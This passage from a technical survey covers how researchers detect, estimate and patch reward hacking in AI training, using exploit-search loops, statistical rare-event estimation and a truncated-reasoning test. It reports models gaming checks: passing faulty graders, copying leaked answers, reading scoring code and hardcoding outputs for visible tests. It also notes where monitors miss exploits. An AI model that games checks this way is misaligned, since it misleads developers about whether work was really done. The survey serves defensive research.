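RAID produces a list of effective strategies, and a person has to decide which of them are exploits. An earlier method from Electronic Arts and the University of Florence tried to automate part of this decision by using human demonstrations. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, built a large three-dimensional game map and planted bugs in it, such as walls that a player could pass through. They recorded six demonstrations of the intended way to reach each of four places, then trained agents on the reward

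R = αC + (1 − α)I + G,

where C rewards curiosity, I rewards imitating the demonstrations and G rewards reaching the goal. The weight α is a random number from 0 to 1 that changes with each attempt. At 0 the agent copies people, and at 1 it looks for a completely different way to the same place.

To measure curiosity, one neural network learns to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. Its prediction error is low in situations that the agents visit often and high in unfamiliar ones. The program flags attempts that reached the goal through situations with a high average error.

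| Training | Situations visited (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed, equal mixture | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |
| Varying mixture (CCPT) | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |

Curious agents explored most of the map and ran into ten bugs, but the program recognised only three because it had no demonstrations to show which routes were normal. The varying mixture covered less ground but found more bugs and flagged them all. The demonstrations served only as a baseline, so a harmless shortcut would probably have been flagged too. Sestini and colleagues also note that their agents can miss bugs far from the demonstrated routes.

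When a program computes the reward, a stricter program can help identify exploits. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested deliberately faulty checkers for maths answers, code and the structured commands that models send to tools. He paired each with a stricter version and counted a wrong answer as an exploit if only the faulty checker accepted it. A simple search through a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-command trials.

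These bugs were easy to find because Ray had put them there and chosen templates that could trigger them. An exploit that fooled both checkers would cause no disagreement. Some disagreements are only about format. Math-Verify, an existing open-source checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's strict rules counted as wrong. All ten contained the correct value, but not in the required form. Whether these are exploits depends on what the designers wanted. Planted loopholes, such as the "admin" folder used by Roth and colleagues, avoid this uncertainty but reveal only the exploits that a designer has thought to include.

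### Searching systems of rules

Laws and contracts also reward some outcomes and penalise others, so a model can search them for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and used those amendments as the answer key. Another 20 contain invented loopholes, and the last 20 move those same loopholes to fictional worlds.

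In SocioHack, the model Qwen3-30B-A3B read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote a plan to earn a high score. Its instructions did not mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated the plan into specific actions, worked out their consequences under fixed rules and calculated the score. When a plan succeeded through a loophole, the program wrote a patch and added it to the rules. Later plans that violated a patch earned nothing. SocioHack therefore withdraws reward from known exploits, as RAID does, but defines the exploits in words.

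Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three searches that left the model's weights unchanged. *Best-of-N* sampled all the plans at once, *IterPrompt* showed the model each new patch, and *EvoPrompt* combined and altered successful plans. Each method was limited to 60 plans per rule system. The table gives the average share of the answer key that each search recovered.

| Search | Historical | Invented | Fictional |
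|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| IterPrompt | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules. On those rules, IterPrompt did worse than sampling everything at once, even though it was given its own growing list of patches. Telling a model which exploits no longer work was therefore not enough to make it find others.

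The advantage disappeared on the other rule systems. Liu and colleagues suggest that these concentrate on a planted loophole, which leaves little else to find. Withdrawing reward should help most when there are many exploits, but a developer doesn't know how many there are. Like the hockey experiment, this one measures the rediscovery of known loopholes. The historical loopholes are publicly documented, and Qwen's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

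A search can also exploit its own simulator. To test for this, the researchers asked the policy model which of two plans would score higher. It was right only 53.7% of the time, which suggests it had not simply learned which plans did well in the simulator. People also accepted the simulator's interpretation of a plan's actions in about 90% of their judgments.

### Why an unmatched strategy may not be new

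Liu and colleagues also tried to count loopholes that were missing from the answer key. They removed near-duplicate strategies, then asked a language model whether each remaining strategy exploited a loophole that one of the known amendments would close. Strategies that matched no amendment counted as novel. With reinforcement learning, the share of novel strategies was 12.8% on the historical rules, 34.2% on the invented ones and 32.6% on the fictional ones, higher than with IterPrompt or EvoPrompt in each case.

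A strategy that doesn't match the answer key can count as a success or a failure, depending on the metric. Suppose a search produces 20 distinct strategies and 17 match the key. The other three count as errors in its precision, which is 85%, and as discoveries in its novelty, which is 15%. Neither number shows whether they are errors or discoveries.

An unmatched strategy may be impossible to carry out, or it may be an ordinary plan that exploits nothing. The judge may also have missed a match. People checked 50 pairs of strategies and amendments that the judge had called different and found that four matched. Feasibility is a particular concern in the fictional worlds, where a language model gave the strategies from reinforcement learning an average feasibility rating of 1.86 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.80 for the historical rules. Liu and colleagues accept that these novelty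 figures need feasibility checks.

A run on US drug-patent rules gives better evidence. Its first patches resembled a 2003 law and a 2013 Supreme Court decision. Later patches resembled proposals that Congress had considered but not passed, to limit patent lawsuits and the switching of patients to slightly altered drugs. The enacted reforms did not address these later loopholes, though legislators already knew about them.

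### Patching and searching again

Patching loopholes did not stop the model from finding more. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five of the historical rule systems. No run beat its own best score after round 50, but the model kept finding loopholes, from 12 in the rules for basketball salaries to 65 in those for airline tickets. Later plans often followed the wording of the patches but used the same mechanism as earlier ones, so some of these loopholes may be variations of a single one. Making the penalties in the scoring rules 20 times larger delayed the first success, but the model still recovered most of the historical loopholes.

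Software tests allow more direct measurement, because researchers can attack the patched version with a different model. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automated the cycle with a "hacker" that looks for an exploit, a "fixer" that patches the checker and a "solver" that makes sure honest work still passes. The project also produced the Terminal Wrench collection of exploits.

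On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, the researchers tested the patched checker with 133 attacks based on publicly reported exploits. Their success rate fell from 62% to 0% by the eighth round and stayed there. But the loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped the loop after 14 rounds. A developer who tested only the published exploits would have seen no successful attacks in the last six rounds and missed the new ones.

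The final checker also rejected every honest solution by the two models tested, because the patches had blocked a standard method of loading code. The researchers missed this because, to save time, they had replaced the solver with a single reference solution that did not use that method. After they relaxed two of the defences, 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed and the attacks still failed. A low attack success rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the pass rate for honest work.

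In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method and ran it on 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. GPT-5.6 Luna searched for exploits and repaired the checkers. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked the repaired checkers with and without access to their code.

| Stage | Attacks that succeed, code hidden | Attacks that succeed, code visible | Honest attempts that pass |
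|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Checker moved out of the agent's reach | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

With the code hidden, most of the improvement came from moving the checker and from the first few rounds. Attacks succeeded less often after each stage when the code was visible, but most still worked at the end. Repeated repair worked better than a single repair. When the fixer patched up to 15 successful attacks together, 24.5% of attacks still succeeded with the code hidden and 83.3% with it visible. Once a patch blocks one exploit, the search can turn up another, which a process that stops after one repair would miss.

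A patch can also reject honest solutions that nobody has seen yet. In one task, a proposed patch accepted all 11 recorded honest solutions but would have rejected a new one that relied on a different file. Zeng and colleagues caught the mistake because they had a model solve the task from scratch after each patch. When they removed all such checks, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

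One fix is sometimes enough to stop the reward hacking that developers can see. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its answers with complicated code, which led an AI judge to wrongly accept them. A general check on the style of the answers stopped this, and the researchers saw no further reward hacking. The exploit appeared in search tasks that required only one action that changed anything, so the agent may have had few other ways to cheat.

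AI companies now search their training environments in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated reviews of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it paused changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still escaped detection. In others, the automated monitors flagged a real flaw, but human reviewers dismissed it as a false alarm and the environment stayed in training.

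## Estimating exploits too rare to observe

When a search or test finds no exploit, the developer still doesn't know how often the policy uses exploits that someone has described, or whether it can produce ones that nobody has. Statistical methods can often put an upper bound on the rate of a described exploit, but they help much less with undescribed ones.

Suppose a policy uses a certain exploit in a share p of its rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that n of them contain no exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. After 10,000 rollouts with no exploit, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to about 300 exploits in a million rollouts, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million clean rollouts. At a rate of 0.03%, a training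 run with 10,000 responses per step could produce about three exploits at every step. If the grader accepted them all, they would have more exposure than some exploits that took over in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues.

The rule covers only exploits that the detector would catch. If it catches a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(dn). GPT-5.4 caught 44% of the exploits in *Terminal Wrench* when it saw only actions and results. At that rate, 10,000 clean rollouts give a limit of about 0.07%. For an exploit that nobody has described, d is unknown and may be zero, in which case there is no limit.

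Rollouts on the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If the 10,000 rollouts are 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the policy could still cheat regularly on up to about 3% of new tasks.

Small tests can miss rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several language models 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

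### Counting the kinds seen only once

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the chance that the next sample is of a new kind. If f₁ kinds appear exactly once in n samples, the *Good-Turing estimate* of this chance is f₁/n. The reason is that if we remove one sample at random, its kind is missing from the remaining samples only if it appeared exactly once, which has probability f₁/n. The next sample is in almost the same position, except that we compare it with n samples instead of n − 1.

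EleutherAI collected about 10,000 attempts at coding problems from a model early in its training and observed two exploits, each of a different type. If honest attempts count as one common type, f₁ is 2, and the chance that the next attempt shows a third type of exploit is about 0.02%. If EleutherAI had observed no exploits, f₁ and the estimate would both have been 0, so the rule of three is safer when testing finds nothing.

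An estimate this small is also imprecise. For n independent samples, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the error at 1/n + 2.42√(ln(80)/n) with 95% confidence. For 10,000 samples, that is about 5 percentage points, or 250 times the estimate. The bound has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error may be far smaller, but the developer can't rely on that.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. It compares a tester to an ecologist who has caught some of the insects in a forest and wants to know how many species are still uncaught. In one example, each path through the program's code counts as a species. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images.

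| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million |

No input crashed the program. A crash would have been a new kind of event, so Böhme uses the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind as an upper limit on the chance of a crash. After 12 hours, the rule of three gives a much lower limit for detectable crashes, about 0.05 in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for misbehavior that doesn't cause a crash, because it also counts new paths on which that happens.

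Estimating how many kinds remain is harder. If f₁ kinds have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, a standard estimate of the number still unseen is f₁²/(2f₂). For the fuzzer AFL, this gives about 1,430 unseen paths after 12 hours and 107 after 24 hours. AFL found about 300 more in the next six days.

To use these methods on an AI agent, a developer must decide what counts as a kind of behaviour. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to machine learning systems, calls this a key step and notes that finer categories capture more detail but leave fewer examples in each. Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 rollouts into kinds and 40 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next rollout is of a new kind is then about 0.4%, but that rollout may be a legitimate new solution rather than an exploit. An exploit may also not count as new. If the categories describe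 only the final program, a copied reference solution falls into the same category as a correct answer the agent worked out itself.

### When the policy keeps changing

Both the rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate assume that all samples come from the same distribution. AFL violates this assumption because it keeps inputs that reached new paths and alters them further. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well, since the distribution changed more slowly as testing went on, but they missed sudden jumps. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5% of the statements in libjpeg-turbo, and the forecast for the fifteenth minute was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

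In later work, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out that the chance of finding a particular error rises as a greybox fuzzer learns. When the estimated risk looks acceptable, an engineer may still need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

Reinforcement learning can change the distribution even more, because each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. Other kinds of training can also change it. When EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on examples, four types of exploit first appeared in direct samples at training step 25 or later. By step 76, the model used them in 33% of its attempts at the relevant problems. A developer can freeze the policy and sample it again, but the new estimate applies only to that version.

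### Sampling from a model that cheats more often

*Importance sampling* estimates the rate of a rare event by sampling from a different model, called the *proposal*, that produces the event more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the policy writes response x, q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it, and E(x) equal 1 if x contains the exploit and 0 otherwise. The exploit's rate under the policy is

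Σ p(x)E(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × E(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's responses, with each exploit weighted by p(x)/q(x). Suppose the policy uses an exploit once in 100,000 responses and the proposal uses it once in ten. A sample of 1,000 responses from the proposal will contain about 100 exploits. If each has a weight of 0.0001, the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or one in 100,000. Sampling the policy directly would take an average of 100,000 responses to produce one exploit.

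Angell and colleagues built their proposals by shifting a model's internal activity towards harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's weights instead and tested events as rare as one in a billion. When the event was a particular token (a word or part of one) appearing with a probability below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation used to train the proposal.

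These methods need a precise test for the event, so they can estimate the rate of an exploit only if someone has described it. Even then, they can fail if the policy reaches the exploit in a way that the proposal distribution rarely samples. Suppose an exploit can come about in two ways.

| How the exploit comes about | Probability under the policy | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples |
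|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate cheating | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| Accident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The true rate is about one in 1,000, but nearly every sample of 1,000 responses contains only deliberate cheating and gives an estimate of about one in a million. About once in 1,000 repetitions, an accident appears and pushes the estimate up to around 100%. The estimate is therefore correct on average but almost always far too low.

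The usual warning sign of an unreliable estimate is a wide spread in the weights. Here the 100 observed weights are identical, so the estimate looks reliable. Yang and colleagues warn that this kind of check can pass even when the proposal misses an important part of the event.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some methods often return an estimate of exactly zero when they search for inputs that trigger a very rare output and find none. They also show that the best method depends on which errors matter more. In their tests, a method that tended to overestimate could do better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, while their own less biased method often did better when the scoring penalised both errors about equally.

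### Borrowing a cheating model's reasoning

EleutherAI designed a proposal specifically for reward hacking, called *reasoning interpolation*. It assumes that a reasoning model will usually think about how to cheat before it does so. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on coding problems paired with exploits, without any reasoning in between. This copy is the *donor*.
2. Let the donor reason about the problems and answer them. It still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally showed that it meant to.
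3. Give the start of the donor's reasoning to the original model, the *subject*, as if the subject had written it. This is the *prefix*.
4. Let the subject continue, and check whether its answer contains the exploit.

If y is the prefix, the estimated exploit rate for a problem is the average of

E × p(y)/q(y),

where E is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the subject would write the prefix itself, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would. EleutherAI then averages the results over all problems with the same type of exploit. For example, suppose the donor writes a prefix once in 100 attempts and the subject would write it once in 10 million. The weight is 0.00001. If the subject then cheats 4% of the time, this prefix contributes 0.0000004 on average.

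The donor's fine-tuning did not include reasoning, so its reasoning should still resemble the subject's. Consistent with this, the subject was about 440,000 times more likely, by average log-probability, to write the donor's five-word prefixes than ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request. The donor's prefixes also led to exploits 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit and tested it on ten others. The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and compared the estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling.

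| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was almost 100,000 times lower than the measured rate. The measured rate is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is unlikely to be below about 0.002%, which is still thousands of times the estimate. The estimates became roughly accurate only when exploits were common enough to find by direct sampling. Two of the later estimates in the table are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, because the weights varied so widely.

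### Predicting which exploits will emerge

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their absolute values. EleutherAI used the trend to predict whether the rate of each exploit type would exceed 10% at any point in training. Using only the first few checkpoints, reasoning interpolation reached an AUROC of 1.00. Prefixes from a donor in another model family reached 0.82, Claude's prefixes 0.52, and the probability of example exploits 0.45.

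EleutherAI gives several reasons to discount the perfect score. It comes from 16 cases, of which six crossed the threshold and ten did not. Eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly required distinguishing models trained to exploit from models that weren't. The training exploits also closely resembled the test exploits in style and format. In a real reinforcement learning run, a developer would have to predict which exploits emerge from the same training, and the model might find one that nobody was monitoring.

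The early exploits help explain why the estimated rates were so low. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before these exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% |

Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code that fooled the checker. The donor's prefixes were about cheating from the start, so they missed these exploits, much like the accidents in the hypothetical table. A word search can't prove that the model didn't intend to cheat, but these exploits looked accidental to the researchers, and only later ones began to look deliberate.

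This weakens the method even for described exploits. EleutherAI knew which flaws the checkers had and what an exploit of each would look like, but not how the model would start using them. A proposal that includes innocent mistakes might give better estimates, though a developer would have to anticipate those mistakes. EleutherAI also notes that a developer could estimate the rate of one class of exploit precisely and still overlook a more common class.

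### Extrapolating from the riskiest tasks

Another approach is to look for a pattern in how risk varies between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most prompts may have a negligible probability, in which case much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The highest probability in a set of prompts usually increases as the set grows.

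Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores in a test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a larger set of prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% of at least 10⁻⁴. Narrowing the group tenfold shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent would be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then trigger the behaviour in about 1.7% of responses, even though it might never have appeared in the test.

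Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That share fell to 72% across a wider range of test sizes. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

For reward hacking, the prompts could be coding tasks and the behaviour a known exploit. The method would then estimate how bad the worst task in a large training run might be, whereas importance sampling estimates the rate on tasks the developer already has. The two can work together, because Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities. Without such a method, a described exploit that never appears in the samples has a measured probability of zero on every task, which leaves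 no line to fit.

The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to sets at most 1,000 times larger and did not test whether the forecasts hold when the kind of prompt changes. Continued training is a separate problem because it changes the model's elicitation probabilities even if the tasks stay the same. The developer cannot measure an exploit's elicitation probability without a description of the exploit.

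### Reusing samples when someone describes a new exploit

If a developer learns of an exploit only after the sampling is finished, an importance-sampling proposal built for the old exploits may be useless, because it may never produce the new one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. At intervals, their program copies partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weights of the remaining responses so that the estimate stays correct on average. If the developer later broadens the definition of the event, they can rescore the same responses.

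The test used a small model that wrote stories, and the original event was a toxicity score above 5. Lowering the threshold to 3 raised the true probability from about 4 in 100,000 to 29 in 100,000. Two methods whose proposals were built for the original event then gave estimates about 60% off when they reused their samples, while estimates from versions of the new method were off by 1% to 14%.

Lowering the threshold added milder cases of the same behaviour, which is an easier test than adding a new type of exploit. The program still uses the original event to decide which partial responses to copy. If a new exploit comes from responses that seemed unpromising, the stored samples may not contain it, and the developer would then get an estimate of zero.

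## Signs of a shortcut that need no known exploit

To estimate how often a policy uses an exploit, a developer needs a description of it. Some detectors need no such description because they check for a side effect that many exploits may share, such as a reward earned with too little work. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents could copy the missing code from a project's version history, which shortened their runtimes. Zhong and colleagues report that after the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds and MiniMax-M2.1's from 826 to 2,947. A developer could have noticed the short runtimes without knowing about the loophole, although a more capable model might also have finished quickly.

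Too little work is a narrower sign of a shortcut than distance from a trusted policy, because an honest new solution may look unusual but won't necessarily appear to have taken too little work.

### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The truncated-reasoning test, called TRACE, measures how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can get the reward. The total length of the reasoning is a poor measure of work, because a model that takes its answer from a leaked hint can still write a long derivation. An unrelated benchmark of 517 coding rollouts, from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, is also called TRACE.

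The test has five steps:

1. Take a response that earned the reward and cut its reasoning at several points.
2. At each cut, insert markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Grade the forced answers with the proxy reward. In maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and used the share that earned the reward. In coding, they usually took one program and used the share of tests that it passed.
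4. Plot this expected reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

Two models can both give an accepted answer to a maths problem even though one worked it out and the other copied it from a hint in the question.

| Response | 0% kept | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
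|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Copied from the hint | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

The area between two neighbouring cuts is the average of their two rewards times 0.25. If the average area before reinforcement learning was 0.35, the test flags only the second response. For that response, the model could give the accepted answer with almost none of its reasoning, so the rest of the derivation contributed little to the answer.

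None of these steps refers to a particular exploit. The forced answers don't have to match the final one, because the test checks only whether they earn the reward. For example, if a faulty grader accepts every negative number, a model can give a different negative number at each cut and still have a large area.

### Comparison with monitors that read the reasoning

Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of loophole in maths and coding problems, then trained small open models on them with reinforcement learning.

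| Task | Leaked answer | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer appears before the question, disguised as a problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Coding | The prompt contains a correct solution and tells the model not to use it, or to admit it if it does | Accepts any program containing the word "else" |

To label the responses, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one or repaired the grader. A response counted as an exploit if it earned the reward only with the loophole in place. They compared the truncated-reasoning test with language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it was genuine, a 72-billion-parameter model for maths and a 32-billion-parameter one for coding. They scored each method by *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The test improved on the language models' F1 by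 over 65% in maths and over 30% in coding.

With the faulty maths grader, one model derived the value 22 and then gave −22 as its answer. The text available to a monitor is an ordinary derivation with a minus sign added at the end. The truncated-reasoning test caught this kind of response because the model already gave negative answers when its reasoning was cut off early and it was forced to answer.

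Both methods did worse on code than on maths when the researchers had to find the exploits of a single model trained on leaked answers. The test's F1 was near 1.0 in maths and about 0.6 in coding, while the monitor's was about 0.7 in maths and below 0.1 in coding. The test's F1 in maths still exceeded 0.8 when only about a quarter of the training problems leaked their answers, which is closer to a real dataset with one bad source.

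The test can't be used on a model that doesn't write reasoning. The smallest coding model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to skip the reasoning and write a program with "else" in it, so the researchers had to exclude that model.

The test did less well in a later comparison. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) ran it on models in which exploits were still spreading. The test had an F1 of about 60% for coding and for logic puzzles, and at most 53% in the early steps of maths training. Those early steps matter most to a developer who wants to stop an exploit before it takes over. One researcher worked on both papers, so the comparison isn't an independent check.

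### From suspicious scores to a loophole

A high score indicates that a response may contain a shortcut, but not what the shortcut is. To identify the shortcut used by the maths model trained on partly leaked data, Wang, Joshi and colleagues divided its responses into two clusters using only their scores, then asked a language model how the clusters differed. It identified the problem numbers as the loophole. When they used the reasoning monitor's verdicts to form the clusters instead, the comparison did not reveal the loophole.

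However, the comparing model was told in its instructions that the exploits "typically have hints at the beginning" of the question, which is where the researchers had put the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the scores separated the two kinds of response well enough for a model told where to look to find the difference, but not that the model would have found an unknown kind of loophole. Wang and colleagues also expect real loopholes to be subtler and harder to extract from the text.

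### When cheating takes work

The test works only if cheating is easier than solving the problem. There is some evidence that ease affects how often agents cheat. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents did machine learning tasks that each offered an optional shortcut. Judges classified 70.7% of final solutions as reward hacking when the dataset had 100 rows, and 47.9% when it had 100,000. The paper suggests that larger datasets made an honest solution easier to find.

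An exploit can also be complicated and still use fewer tokens than the honest work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives agents tasks that take hours, such as writing a C compiler from scratch. Several attempted exploits took more than 30 steps, but the attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. None of them earned any reward, so these figures don't show how many tokens a successful exploit would need.

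Total effort can mislead a detector if an agent works honestly before taking a shortcut. In one SWE-Marathon run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 worked on a compiler for about 513 steps before it gave up on some features and wrote code to produce the outputs that the visible tests expected. Its total effort would not have looked suspiciously low, so a detector would have to examine the part of the run that produced the reward.

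Making exploits harder may also remove the sign that this kind of detector relies on, which is that shortcuts take less work than honest solutions. SWE-Marathon's defences are meant to make obvious shortcuts take at least as much work as the intended solution. If they succeed, the remaining exploits will take at least that much work too.

Wang and colleagues studied a small version of this problem by disguising the leaked answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to use the hint when the calculation had more steps, but all eventually earned close to the maximum reward. Because they had to write out the calculation, the 72-billion-parameter monitor could catch them by reading it, although it missed many exploits that used the answer directly.

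An exploit that a model works out in its reasoning should therefore be easier to spot by reading that reasoning but harder to detect by truncating it. For instance, o3 set out in its reasoning to take the answer from METR's scoring code. If a developer had cut that reasoning early, the forced answer would probably have failed, and the area would have been small. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the model finish its reasoning quickly instead of demanding the answer at once, but they did not test this.

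### When honest work is easy

The opposite error occurs when a model solves an easy problem honestly and then writes reasoning it didn't need. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B answer multiple-choice questions before they finished reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the early answers predicted the final ones accurately. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the early answers started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed.

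Boppana and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Neither case involved an exploit, yet the truncated-reasoning test would give many of the MMLU-Redux responses a large area if they earned a reward.

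The problem may grow as models improve. In Boppana and colleagues' DeepSeek comparison, the probe could predict the final answer earlier in larger models. A smaller experiment in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) fits this pattern, finding almost no early signal in a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Redux. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a probe identified the final letter 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter.

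Wang and colleagues reduced the risk of false alarms by selecting hard maths problems. They also propose measuring how much the trained model's score has risen on clean questions and adjusting the threshold by that amount. The developer must be confident that these questions contain no loophole. Multiple-choice questions are also difficult, because a model can guess the answer early and then use its reasoning only to justify the guess.

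### The clean starting point

The test takes its threshold from the model before reinforcement learning, on the assumption that this model is honest. The model's average score should still be fairly high, because it earns most of its rewards on easy problems, which need little reasoning. A trained model that needs even less reasoning on harder problems is therefore suspicious.

If the starting model already cheats, the threshold rises. Suppose its honest responses have an average area of 0.3 and its exploits an average of 0.9. With no exploits, the threshold is 0.3. If 20% of the rewarded responses are exploits, the threshold is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, and if half are, it is 0.6. Even at 0.6, the test would flag a typical exploit from this model, but it would miss a new one with an area of 0.5.

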